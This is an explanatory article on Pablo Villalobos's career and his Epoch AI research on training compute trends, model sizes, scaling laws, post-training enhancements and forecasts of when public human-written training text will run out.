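# Pablo Villalobos: career and research on AI scaling

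## Who is Pablo Villalobos, and how did he come to AI forecasting?

Pablo Villalobos researches how fast artificial intelligence is advancing and what resources it uses. He studied mathematics and computer science in Madrid, worked as a software engineer, and in 2022 helped found Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI systems and projects trends from it. His best-known work is a forecast of when language model developers will run short of human-written training text. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) sets out the forecast for a general audience. He is now a Research Scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation, where he works on threat modeling, which means working out step by step how a harm could come about, how likely it is and where someone could stop it.

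His GovAI profile, *Pablo Villalobos*, lists bachelor's degrees in mathematics and computer science from the Complutense University of Madrid, and work as a software engineer before Epoch. The author note under the 2022 article on training data adds that he chose to leave engineering for AI. Neither source names the employer or gives dates. The note lists his interests as the economic consequences of advanced AI and the role of better algorithms in its progress. Jaime Sevilla, his co-author on all the early work and later Epoch's director, studied the same two subjects at the same university, finishing a five-year double degree in 2019, according to his *cv*.

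### Parameters, tokens and compute

A machine-learning model is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training means adjusting them until the model's output fits a large set of examples. A language model processes its examples as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Processing each token takes arithmetic, and training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication.

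Take a small language model with 1 billion parameters and suppose its developers train it on 20 billion tokens. The rules of thumb in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* give the cost. For each token, each parameter typically takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass through the model costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change. The backward pass involves two calculations, each about as long as the forward pass, so it adds another 4 FLOP. That makes 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

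6 × 1 billion × 20 billion = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP

Twice the parameters would double the bill, and so would twice the text.

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relates a model's error to its parameters, training data and training compute. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that every tenfold increase in compute cut the error by a fifth. If the small model above had an error of 1.0, a model with ten times its compute would have an error of 0.8, and one with a hundred times its compute would have 0.64. If error falls predictably with scale, a forecaster who counts parameters and FLOP to measure how fast scale is growing can say something about models that nobody has built yet. Theory does not settle how much parameters, data and compute each matter, and Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) gives this as the reason for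 gathering large amounts of historical data instead.

### From a brain survey to a dataset

Villalobos's oldest listed post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, is *Survey on cortical uniformity* (February 2021), written with Sevilla. They asked neuroscientists whether the human cortex runs on one general principle or on many specialised parts, a question with some bearing on how general an artificial system could be. Only six of the 135 experts they contacted replied, so they asked the forum's readers to predict what the majority answer would have been if more had responded. The project contributed little to neuroscience, but it was an early exercise in forecasting for Villalobos.

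The dataset that led to Epoch began around the same time. In an interview with Filan, *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, Sevilla recalled being frustrated by how loosely people talked about AI progress when there were already plenty of systems to measure. So he and Villalobos started recording the model size and training resources for about a hundred important machine-learning papers.

They began by compiling parameter counts, and had more than 100 entries by the time of Sevilla's call for volunteers, *parameter count of ml systems through time*. Sevilla conceded there that the number of parameters is hardly the most important fact about a system, but it is easy to estimate. One reader objected that parameters are not all alike. A "mixture-of-experts" model sends each input through only a few of its many sub-networks, so a model with 1.3 trillion parameters might use about 20 billion of them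 on a given input, whereas GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, uses nearly all of its 175 billion. The reader suggested that counting operations would make the two kinds of model comparable, and the project later moved in that direction.

Sevilla, Villalobos and Juan Felipe Cerón first compiled parameter counts, publishing *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning* in June 2021 with data on 139 systems from 1952 onwards. They chose notable systems, judged by citations (more than 1,000), awards and historical importance, and read through hundreds of technical papers to find the counts. Where a paper described several sizes of one model, they usually took the main version or the largest.

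They found that from 2000 until some point between 2016 and 2018, parameter counts doubled every 18 to 24 months in every domain they looked at. Growth then sped up for language models, whose parameter counts doubled every 4 to 8 months. More surprisingly, they saw no jump in model size around 2011 to 2012, when deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, took off. They took this as a sign that deep learning rose because a steadily improving family of methods had overtaken its rivals, more than because of a sudden algorithmic breakthrough.

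They had too little data to establish that reading, and claimed only weak support for it. They estimated the doubling times by looking at a graph, and the post is not quite consistent about them, since it also gives 3 to 5 months for recent language models. The sample leaned towards academic papers, papers in English, recent systems, and models whose developers had set out to test how large a model could get. If the sample had more models of this last kind in its later years, it would show faster growth in size than the field as a whole. They also admitted to a bias towards systems they found impressive. They offered $5 for every error found or system added, up to a total of $600.

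It seems fair to call Villalobos one of the project's two originators, because Sevilla names him as the person he started it with, both in his recollection and in his call for volunteers. The post lists Villalobos second of three authors, but when Sevilla announced the dataset on the Effective Altruism Forum, he put Villalobos first and himself last. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and the authors thanked its Spanish community for giving the project a place to start. Villalobos was later first author of a 2022 paper on the same subject, *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*, with Sevilla and colleagues.

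### How to estimate compute that nobody reported

Training compute is harder to collect than parameter counts because papers often leave it out. Epoch AI's guide describes two ways to reconstruct it, both building on earlier work at OpenAI.

One method is to count operations, as in the small example above. The guide does this for the Transformer, the 2017 design that later language models build on. A forward pass takes about 3.1 × 10⁸ FLOP per token, and the forward and backward passes together take three times that. Training ran for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each, so the total is roughly 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

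The other way needs no knowledge of the model's design. It multiplies the training time by the number of chips, their peak speed and their utilization rate, which is the share of peak speed that they reach in practice. The guide's example is Image GPT, an image model from OpenAI. OpenAI disclosed that one version took roughly 2,500 "V100-days", the work that a single Nvidia V100 chip does in 2,500 days. The chip's data sheet gives a top speed of 125 × 10¹² operations per second, and a day has 86,400 seconds. With an assumed utilization of 30%, the sum is:

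0.30 × (125 × 10¹²) × 2,500 × 86,400 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

This involves some guesswork. OpenAI did not report the numerical precision it used, which affects the chip's speed, so the guide assumes the faster setting, as a company would probably choose it. The 30% is also a judgement. When a paper does not name the chip, the guide recommends using the average peak speed of the chips in that year's papers. Still, for the few models where the researchers could try both methods, the results differed by at most a factor of 1.7.

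Villalobos appears to have played a small part in the guide by Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*. The guide lists him last of its six authors, and the forum summary by Sevilla and colleagues lists only the other five.

### Three eras of training compute

The group, now six people, used these methods to redo the historical study with compute in place of parameters. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), they collected 123 milestone systems and set aside a handful that used unusually little compute for their time. They then fitted straight lines to the logarithm of training compute against publication date, so that each line represents a constant doubling time. To test how much errors in the data could affect the results, they repeated the fit on 1,000 random resamples, each time multiplying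 every compute estimate by a random factor between one half and two.

| Trend | Period | Systems in the fit | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deep learning | 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0–29.3 |
| Deep learning, regular scale | 2010–2022 | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3–9.0 |
| Large scale | Sept. 2015–2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7–17.1 |

Before 2010, training compute grew at about the pace of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. After that it grew several times faster. In late 2015 a separate group of much larger models from big companies appeared, starting with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system. These models took 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train as ordinary systems of the same years.

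The six-month doubling time was probably the most important finding at the time, because it corrected a widely used figure. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, had reported in 2018 that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months, based on about 15 systems. Over five years, doubling every 3.4 months multiplies compute by about 200,000, while doubling every six months multiplies it by about 1,000. Another analyst, Alex Lyzhov, had argued that growth stalled after 2018, with a doubling time of more than two years. Sevilla and colleagues thought both results came from fitting a single line to a few systems when there were two separate trends.

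That explanation depends on the split between regular and large-scale models, which is the weakest part of the paper. The authors first decided by eye which models were large-scale, then looked for a statistical cut-off that would reproduce their choice. They settled on models more than 0.76 standard deviations above the average (in log compute) for their time. Epoch AI reports that other cut-offs gave much the same trend, which gives the split some support, but the authors say in the paper that they are not confident in it. It is also unclear whether compute grew more slowly for the large models than for the rest. The two intervals in the table overlap, and the authors allowed that the slowdown might be noise. In a check on record-setting models, the result changed depending on whether two versions of AlphaGo were included. With them, compute after 2015 doubled about once a year, and without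 them it grew about as fast as it had from 2010 to 2015.

The split also helps explain why Epoch AI puts the growth in training compute since 2010 at a factor of 10 billion, when twelve years of six-month doublings give a factor of only about 17 million. Most of the remainder has to come from the jump to large-scale models, so the 10 billion figure describes the largest training runs, not a typical system.

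Errors in the individual estimates matter less for the doubling times. When the researchers worked from hardware, they often assumed a utilization rate of 10%, well below the 30% to 40% that their guide recommends. If the higher rates are right, those estimates are three or four times too low, which exceeds the random factor of two the researchers allowed for. But an error that affects all years equally shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope. It would distort the trend only if utilization changed considerably over the period, or if the researchers used the hardware method much more in some years than in others. The dataset is also limited to the final training run of each system, because papers seldom report the earlier trial runs.

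The main result has held up. Doubling every six months means growing fourfold each year, which is the rate Sevilla gave Filan in 2024, after two more years of data. He added that frontier models were growing at a similar pace. A ten-month doubling time would have meant only about 2.3-fold growth a year, so the apparent slowdown among the largest models either was noise or did not last.

*Compute Trends* lists Villalobos last of its six authors, with the Complutense as his affiliation, but he comes second, after Sevilla, among the nine people the paper asks readers to cite for its underlying data. Sevilla's *publications* page places the paper in the proceedings of the International Joint Conference on Neural Networks.

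## What did he work on at Epoch, and with whom?

Epoch announced its launch on 27 June 2022. It planned to study trends in machine learning and forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Villalobos was on the founding team of seven with Jaime Sevilla, Tamay Besiroglu, Lennart Heim, Eduardo Infante-Roldán, Marius Hobbhahn and Anson Ho. All of them except Infante-Roldán had written the study of training compute with Villalobos.

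The team planned to gather data on the past two decades of machine learning and extrapolate from it, and to build quantitative models of when advanced AI might arrive, using methods from economics and statistics. It would use the trends it found as inputs to the models, which would in turn help it decide which trends were worth measuring. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, was Epoch's fiscal sponsor, so Epoch could operate before it had its own legal and financial structure. Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and Neil Thompson of MIT advised the team.

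One early reader asked whether publicising AI trends might encourage companies to build bigger models. A team member replied that companies already had huge incentives to do so. Even so, Epoch had dropped a project or cut details from an article at least three times to avoid drawing attention to a topic.

### Titles and colleagues

Sources differ on whether all seven were "co-founders". The announcement uses only the term "founding team". Epoch AI's staff profile *Jaime Sevilla* lists him as a co-founder, and Heim calls himself one too, but GovAI describes Villalobos only as a former researcher at Epoch AI. "Founding team member" is the safer description of Villalobos. He went from research assistant to staff researcher, the title on his LessWrong profile, where the latest entry is from August 2024.

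Three of the seven are still on staff, according to Epoch AI's team page, *We’re a team of scientists investigating the future of AI*. Sevilla, his most frequent co-author, runs the organisation. Ho worked with Villalobos on the compute and model-size papers and is now a senior researcher, according to Epoch AI's page *Anson Ho*. Infante-Roldán, who goes by Edu Roldán, co-wrote a 2024 report with Villalobos and is a software engineer at Epoch.

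The others have left Epoch. Besiroglu worked with Villalobos on the same papers as Ho and on the 2024 report, and co-founded the start-up Mechanize in 2025. Heim also co-wrote the compute and model-size papers. He now studies how governments can use control over computing power to govern AI, and is an adjunct fellow at GovAI, where Villalobos works. Hobbhahn co-wrote both papers too, and later founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

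### The parameter gap

*Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* came out in July 2022, a few weeks after the launch. Villalobos and colleagues returned to the parameter counts, which by then covered 238 models. They again found that growth had sped up, and dated the change to 2018. Before then, model size doubled every three years or slightly more. Afterwards, a single trend line gives a doubling every four months. But the recent models seemed to form two groups, one below 20 billion parameters and one above 70 billion, with very few in between. If the groups are treated separately, the smaller models doubled in size every eight months and the larger ones did not grow.

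Derek Jones had noticed the gap earlier, and the team wanted to know whether it was due to chance. They simulated 10,000 histories of 238 models each, keeping the real publication dates but scattering the model sizes at random around a steady exponential trend. In each history they recorded the widest gap with at least ten models on either side. They put the probability of a gap as wide as the real one at around 1 in 100,000, which must involve some extrapolation, since 10,000 simulations can't directly measure a probability that small. For language models alone, where most of the gap lies, the probability was 2%, which is suggestive but much less striking.

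Including only the largest model from each paper also removed some models from the range, such as a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM, whose full version had 540 billion parameters. That does not explain why so few developers chose a size in this range for their largest model.

The team tested five explanations:

- **Special hardware.** Jones had suggested that models above about 50 billion parameters need purpose-built computers. But developers had trained most models on both sides of the gap on chips that anyone could rent.
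- **Memory during training.** A single machine with 8 or 16 chips can train a model of up to about 20 billion parameters. Beyond that, engineers must split the model across machines, which takes a lot of work. Once they have done so, they may as well build something much larger. The team was confident that this threshold exists, but the developers they wrote to did not mention it as a major factor.
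- **Memory when running the model.** One chip can hold a 20-billion-parameter model but not one twice the size. The research collective EleutherAI gave this as its reason for stopping at 20 billion. Other groups that wanted to make models widely available built far larger ones anyway.
- **Unequal budgets.** Rich companies might build large models and everyone else small ones. But the rich companies also built many small models, and almost none in the gap.
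- **Competition with GPT-3.** OpenAI's model was ten times larger than any earlier language model, so anyone who wanted to beat it had a reason to go bigger still. Everyone else worked on other problems, such as Arabic or Japanese text.

The team thought the evidence favoured competition with GPT-3 as the explanation, and that the training-memory threshold also played some part. They acknowledged that an earlier tenfold jump, by the 2013 language system Word2vec, had left no gap, which counted against the competition theory. They expected the gap to close within a couple of years. In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, whose largest version had 65 billion parameters.

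### Can scaling laws predict what a task will cost?

Villalobos (2023), in *Scaling laws literature review*, collected dozens of papers on scaling laws published since 2015 and built a database of the laws they reported. He found that a model's error usually passes through three stages as scale grows. It starts at the level of random guessing, then falls along a regular curve, and finally levels off. A common formula for the middle and end of this process is:

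L = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

L is the model's error, N the number of parameters and D the amount of training data. E is the error that remains at any scale, and researchers fit the other constants to experiments. The exponents matter because halving the data term takes four times as much data if b is one half, but sixteen times as much if b is one quarter. Earlier theory often predicted an exponent of 1 or one half, but experiments usually gave less than one half.

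Villalobos's main caution in the review was about transfer, where a model trained on one task goes on to perform another. Error on the first task predicts performance on the second reasonably well when the tasks are similar, but when they are very different, performance also depends on the model's design and training settings, and he found no simple universal law. This complicates forecasting, because the tasks people care about are often unlike predicting text.

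He took up a related problem in April 2023 in *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*. The horizon length of a task is roughly how long a learner must wait for feedback. Someone balancing a pole on their hand gets it in under a second, while someone running a company may wait months or years. The hypothesis is that, for a given size of model, training compute grows in proportion to horizon length. The company task's horizon could be up to 100 million times longer than the pole task's. Training compute would take about 13 years to grow by that factor alone at the fourfold yearly rate that Sevilla reported, so a forecast of transformative AI can depend heavily on horizon length.

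Villalobos reviewed the theory and the published measurements but ran no experiments. The theory gave the hypothesis some support, since long delays make the learning signal noisier and a noisier signal requires more examples. The measurements were inconclusive, and he suspected that OpenAI's researchers had got some of theirs wrong. He also pointed out that developers can avoid much of the extra training by using mostly short tasks and only a few long ones. Language models are already trained this way, first to predict the next token and later on judgements of whole answers.

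He concluded that the hypothesis could not give usable numbers for transformative AI, though he called this conclusion weak. In the comments he advised forecasters to keep a wide range of horizon lengths and perhaps lean towards the shorter ones. Horizon length here refers to a delay in feedback. It differs from the "time horizon" now common in discussions of AI progress, which METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, explains as an amount of human labour.

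### Trading training compute for inference compute

A developer can get better answers from a model by using more computing power to train it or more each time it runs (inference). In July 2023, Villalobos and David Atkinson, a colleague at Epoch, used published results to study how far one could replace the other.

They studied five techniques. Overtraining means training a smaller model on more data than is compute-optimal, so that it is cheaper to run. Pruning removes parameters that contribute little. The other three spend more at inference: Monte Carlo tree search explores many possible moves before choosing one, repeated sampling makes many attempts and selects among them, and chain of thought has the model write out its reasoning. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces their estimates of the largest possible exchange, in orders of magnitude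 (factors of ten):

| Technique | Range in training compute | Range in inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Pruning | about 1 | about 1 |
| Repeated sampling, answers cheap to check | 3 | 6 |
| Repeated sampling, answers costly to check | 1 | 1.45 |
| Chain of thought | no estimate | no estimate |

As a rule of thumb, each technique cuts either training or inference compute by about a factor of 10 and increases the other by somewhat more than that. For instance, DeepMind's programming model AlphaCode could perform as well with a tenth of the training compute if it used about 32 times as much compute at inference.

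Suppose that rate also held for GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train and uses about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. Training on a tenth of the compute saves 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP, but each token of the final answer then costs about 9.2 × 10¹² FLOP more. The break-even point is:

(2.7 × 10²³) ÷ (9.2 × 10¹²) ≈ 29 billion tokens

Below that volume, the lightly trained model is cheaper overall. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once said the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day. At that rate, a popular service would reach 29 billion within hours, but a small team using the model for its own research might never reach it.

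Villalobos and Atkinson thought this mattered for policy because companies would sell versions that were cheap to run, while they or a few customers could use much more inference compute to get stronger results from the same models. They thought developers could save two or three orders of magnitude of compute by combining techniques, but not much more, because techniques that work in similar ways, such as overtraining and pruning, interfere with each other. The largest trade-off, three orders of magnitude for six, applies only where a computer can check answers with little computation, as with formal proofs or programs that must pass a test. They expected few economically important tasks to be like that, though they named hacking and chip design as possible exceptions.

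Epoch AI later used these estimates to argue that developers should spend similar amounts on training and inference. If a tenfold increase in training makes up for a tenfold cut in inference, a lab that spends 1 unit on training and 100 on inference could spend 10 on each without losing performance. Its total would fall from 101 to 20.

All this predates reasoning models, which produce long chains of thought before they answer and were introduced by OpenAI in late 2024. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) compared benchmark scores across models and found a trade-off between training and inference compute close to the 2023 estimate. On a test of graduate-level science questions, models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens to match a score that the others reached with 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla puts the difference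 at 1.4 orders of magnitude, but those token counts differ by a factor of about 14, which is nearer 1.2. Both figures are within the range of 1 to 2 that Villalobos and Atkinson expected. Scores also levelled off eventually, however many tokens the models used. So inference has become a much more important way to improve performance, but training compute still matters.

### Improving a model after training

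*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), the last of his 2023 projects, covered a wider set of techniques. It reviewed post-training enhancements, which improve a model after its initial training. Villalobos was the third of four authors. Tom Davidson, the first author and Epoch's adviser, now appears among Epoch AI's board members and advisers. Jean-Stanislas Denain was then at the University of California, Berkeley, and now leads a research team at Epoch AI, according to Epoch AI's *Jean-Stanislas Denain*. Guillem Bas, the fourth author, was then at the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales.

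Different techniques help with different tasks, and ten extra points on a mathematics test are hard to compare with ten on a test of general knowledge. So Villalobos and his co-authors converted every improvement into a compute-equivalent gain. They took a model's training compute, C, and its score with the enhancement, then estimated C′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need for the same score. The gain is C′/C.

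Toolformer, for example, is a small language model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP to train. On tests of mathematics and factual knowledge it beat GPT-3, which took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, so the gain was equivalent to more than 20 times the training compute. Learning to use the tools added only about 0.1% to Toolformer's training compute. It showed no significant improvement at translation, even though one of its tools was a translator.

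| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training cost | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using several tools (Toolformer) | over 20 on some tests, none on translation | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Chain of thought | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |
| Agent that plans and tests its code (LATS) | over 10 on a coding test | none | about 80 times |
| A second model picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 on a mathematics test | about 0.05% | 200 times |
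| Imitating a stronger model's explanations | about 10 | about 2.5% | unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text | about 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | about 10% | unchanged |

Most of the enhancements had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning typically took less than 1% as much compute as the original training. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single figure. They ran no experiments, and they could often calculate only a lower bound from other researchers' results. Some of the larger models in their comparisons were trained on too little data for their size, which made the enhancements look better than they were. They found smaller gains from chain of thought when they checked it against newer models.

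A high figure can also mean that extra training compute barely improves scores on a particular test. One of their fitted curves implied a gain of 1.2 million, which they considered implausible. Their broad finding, which is more believable, is that cheap techniques can often improve performance on particular tasks as much as a fivefold or greater increase in training compute. Ruiloba Portilla reports that reasoning models have since achieved a gain of about 10 on some benchmarks.

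This mattered for safety because a test before release shows only what a model can do with the techniques available at the time. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommended that evaluators use the best available enhancements and that developers leave a safety margin for future ones. They also warned that rules aimed at large training runs would not cover people who improve an existing model cheaply.

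### Later work

Villalobos was one of seven authors of *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, published on 20 August 2024, according to Epoch AI's profile *Edu Roldán*. It examined whether electric power, chip manufacturing, data or delays inside the computers would stop the growth of training runs. It predicted that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030, about 10,000 times the estimated compute for GPT-4. The Decoder reported that data was the most uncertain of the four constraints.

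His next paper, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025), examined how developers could stay below the training-compute limits that trigger extra oversight in the United States and the European Union, and recommended ways to make those limits harder to avoid. It dates from February 2025 and is the latest of the six papers that the bibliography site CSAuthors lists for him. He is not one of the nine people credited on GATE, the economic model of AI automation that Epoch AI published the following month.

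## How did he estimate when training text would run out, and how has the estimate fared?

Epoch's studies of compute and model size had not covered training data. In September 2022, Villalobos and Anson Ho published *Trends in Training Dataset Sizes*, which covered more than 200 notable models. They counted the separate items each model learned from, using words for language models and images for vision models. Language datasets had grown about 1.7-fold a year, and the largest held nearly 2 trillion words. Image datasets had grown by about a quarter each year.

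People produce new text much more slowly than that, so demand would overtake supply if the trend continued. Two months later, in *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) estimated when this would happen. They projected the growth of datasets, estimated how much data existed, and looked for the year in which demand would catch up with supply.

### The 2022 forecast

The team projected dataset growth in two ways. One extended the past trend. The other started from a forecast of training compute and calculated the compute-optimal amount of data, which is the amount that gives the lowest error when a fixed compute budget is split between parameters and data. Earlier that year, DeepMind researchers had found with their Chinchilla model that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. Since compute is proportional to parameters times data, the best dataset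 size grows with the square root of compute, so a hundred times the compute calls for ten times the data.

The team estimated the supply of text by combining five models. One multiplied the number of internet users by the amount each might write in a year, between 10,000 and 100,000 words. The combined estimate was a supply of 740 trillion words that grows by about 7% a year, but the 90% interval ran from 69 trillion to 71,000 trillion. The team thought a single rich company such as Google could very likely get 100 trillion words. Reaching 10,000 trillion would take a worldwide effort that included recording everyone's phone calls and text messages.

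Developers wanted better text than the average social media post, so the team also estimated a much smaller stock of high-quality text, such as books, scientific papers, news, Wikipedia and filtered web pages. They added up digitised books, papers and public code, assumed these would make up 30% to 50% of a high-quality dataset, and arrived at about 9 trillion words. That was less than five times the size of the largest dataset at the time.

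The table gives the median year in which each stock would run out, with 90% intervals.

| Stock | If datasets follow the past trend | If datasets follow compute |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | 2024 (2023–2025) | 2024 (2023–2025) |
| Low-quality text | 2032 (2028–2039) | 2040 (2034–2048) |
| Images | 2046 (2037–2062) | 2038 (2032–2049) |

In their summary, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that high-quality text would run out before 2026, low-quality text between 2030 and 2050, and images between 2030 and 2060. They also called it unrealistic to assume that current trends would continue without major gains in data efficiency. They put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040 at only about 20%.

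The 20% figure came from a poll of Epoch staff, not from the model. The team took the geometric mean of the answers, which means multiplying n answers together and taking the nth root. This gives less weight to high answers than an ordinary average does. For example, answers of 10% and 40% would give 20%, while their ordinary average is 25%. The team did not report how many people answered or how much they disagreed.

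Villalobos discussed the paper and his work on scaling laws in a March 2023 episode of The Data Exchange podcast, *Exhaustion of High-Quality Data Could Slow Down AI Progress in Coming Decades* (2023). The episode's title is closer to the team's 20% estimate than to the alarming date of 2026.

### Why the date moved to 2028

In *Will we run out of data?* (June 2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues replaced the two text stocks with a single "effective stock", which is all the public human-written text good enough for training, counted more than once if a model can usefully reread it. They estimated it at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They gave an 80% chance that models would use all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) published the work that July as a position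 paper, *Position* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024).

To measure the web, the team estimated how many pages Google indexes. They chose 100 words, measured how often each appears in a clean sample of web pages, and looked up how many results Google reports for it. If a word occurs on 1% of pages and Google reports 2.5 billion results, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. Their median estimate was 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

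Two findings by other researchers had raised the estimate since 2022. The first was that carefully filtered web text trains models at least as well as curated books and papers. Because there is far more web text, the estimate of usable text rose fivefold. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues had also found that models can be trained on the same text more than once with little loss. Nature reported in December 2024 that training on a text four times taught a model as much as training on the same amount of new text, though the benefit fell off quickly after that. Allowing for repetition multiplied the estimate by another two to five. Starting from about 10 trillion tokens, the two changes give 100 trillion to 250 trillion, which is a little below the published 300 trillion but within its wide uncertainty interval.

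A thirtyfold increase in the stock thus delayed the date by only four years. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. The compute-optimal dataset therefore grows by the square root of five, or about 2.2-fold, each year and takes just over four years to grow thirtyfold. Villalobos told Nature that even ten times as much data would delay the date by only about three years.

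For the same reason, large errors in the estimated stock of text change the forecast date only a little. For example, the team got result counts from Google's programming interface that were about double those on its ordinary search page. If the lower counts are right, the date moves only about ten months earlier.

### How much text would the largest runs need?

Villalobos and colleagues calculated that there would be enough text for a compute-optimal run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which they expected in 2028. A short sum gives the amount of text. Training compute C is about 6 × N × D, for N parameters and D tokens. The Chinchilla result suggests about 20 tokens per parameter, so N = D/20 and:

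C = 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 × D²

D = √(5 × 10²⁸ ÷ 0.3) ≈ 4.1 × 10¹⁴ tokens

That is about 400 trillion tokens for a model with 20 trillion parameters. A stock of 300 trillion tokens in 2024 would reach roughly that size by 2028 if it grew by 7% a year.

Developers with many users often prefer to overtrain, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or 214 per parameter, which is about 11 times the compute-optimal ratio.

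Overtraining brings forward the date when training text runs out. At five times the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, a model trained on 400 trillion tokens has a fifth as many parameters as a compute-optimal model trained on the same text. The training run needs only a fifth of the compute, so developers can do it sooner.

| Overtraining | Tokens per parameter | Compute that uses 400 trillion tokens | Year in the team's forecast |
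|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 2028 |
| 5 times | 100 | 1 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 2027 |
| 100 times | 2,000 | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2025 |

The compute column comes from the simple sum, but the team's main forecast used ranges instead of single numbers and gave equal weight to the compute-based projection and the past trend in dataset sizes. For overtraining, they modelled a company that maximises its profit from selling a model's output, with demand that rises with quality and falls with price. In that model, fivefold overtraining uses up the stock at about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. At 100 tokens per parameter, this is enough compute to train on about 320 trillion tokens, so a smaller stock could explain most of the difference from the table. The hundredfold case depends on how strongly customers respond to price and quality. The team tried out values for these responses but did not measure them.

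A developer who is short of text can also train a larger model on the same text. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that, with the dataset fixed at 300 trillion tokens, larger models could bring gains equivalent to as much as 100 times more compute-optimal training. These gains would require 100 to 1,000 times more compute. Progress could continue at a falling rate for another three to six years before levelling off.

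### Could other data replace public text?

heise online's *AI training with synthetic data*, a 2024 interview, asked Villalobos whether it was an exaggeration to compare "peak data" with peak oil. He granted that the analogy might sound dramatic, but maintained that the internet was "reaching peak production". He expected a transition once models had learned most of what the internet could teach them, probably in two to six years. Developers would then need new sources of knowledge. His co-author Tamay Besiroglu compared the demand for text to a "literal gold rush" in comments carried by Fortune (2024).

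Critics proposed several new sources of data. *We aren't running out of training data*, a post in the newsletter Interconnects, argued that only open data was running out, and pointed to licensing deals and synthetic data. The team had already considered private text, and estimated that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion (a thousand trillion) tokens, enough to delay the bottleneck by about a year and a half. But training on people's messages would gravely violate their privacy, and the text is divided among rival companies.

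Others pointed out that there is much more to learn from than text. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, calculated that a four-year-old has taken in 50 times as much data through sight as a language model gets in training. Villalobos and colleagues tried to count visual data too, treating an image or a second of video as about 30 tokens. They estimated that the world's images amount to a few hundred trillion tokens and online video to about a quadrillion.

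The team's figure of 100 trillion tokens for video seems too low. Ten years of YouTube uploads, at a trillion seconds a year and 30 tokens a second, would come to 300 trillion. Using the higher figure would add little more than a year to the forecast. The team noted that people can increase video production much more easily than writing. Astronomy and genomics produce even more data, but Villalobos told Nature he was "not very hopeful" that these data would help language models.

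Synthetic data, which models generate, is a more serious challenge to the forecast because its supply has no obvious limit. OpenAI said in 2024 that it was generating 100 billion words a day, or more than 36 trillion a year, which is about the size of the largest training datasets at the time. The team replied in 2024 that synthetic data had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow areas such as mathematics and programming.

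Repeatedly training models on the raw output of earlier models also risks model collapse, in which errors build up and rarer kinds of content disappear. Villalobos told heise online that training a model on its own unchecked output is like letting students mark their own exams, where at best they learn nothing and at worst their mistakes become more firmly fixed.

He described a process with more checking, in which several copies of a model would read a book and review it. Other copies would rate the reviews and select the best, and still others would give feedback on them. The models would then use the suggestions to write an improved version of the book. He compared synthetic data to the way people do mathematics, trying different approaches and keeping the ones that work. He doubted that model collapse would be a "really big obstacle", though he thought getting the process right would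 take a lot of work.

His two examples of success were AlphaZero, which mastered Go by playing against itself, and AlphaGeometry, which learned to prove geometry theorems. Each had a clear test of success, winning the game or producing a valid proof. A book review has no such test, so the examples support his view better for mathematics and code than for general writing.

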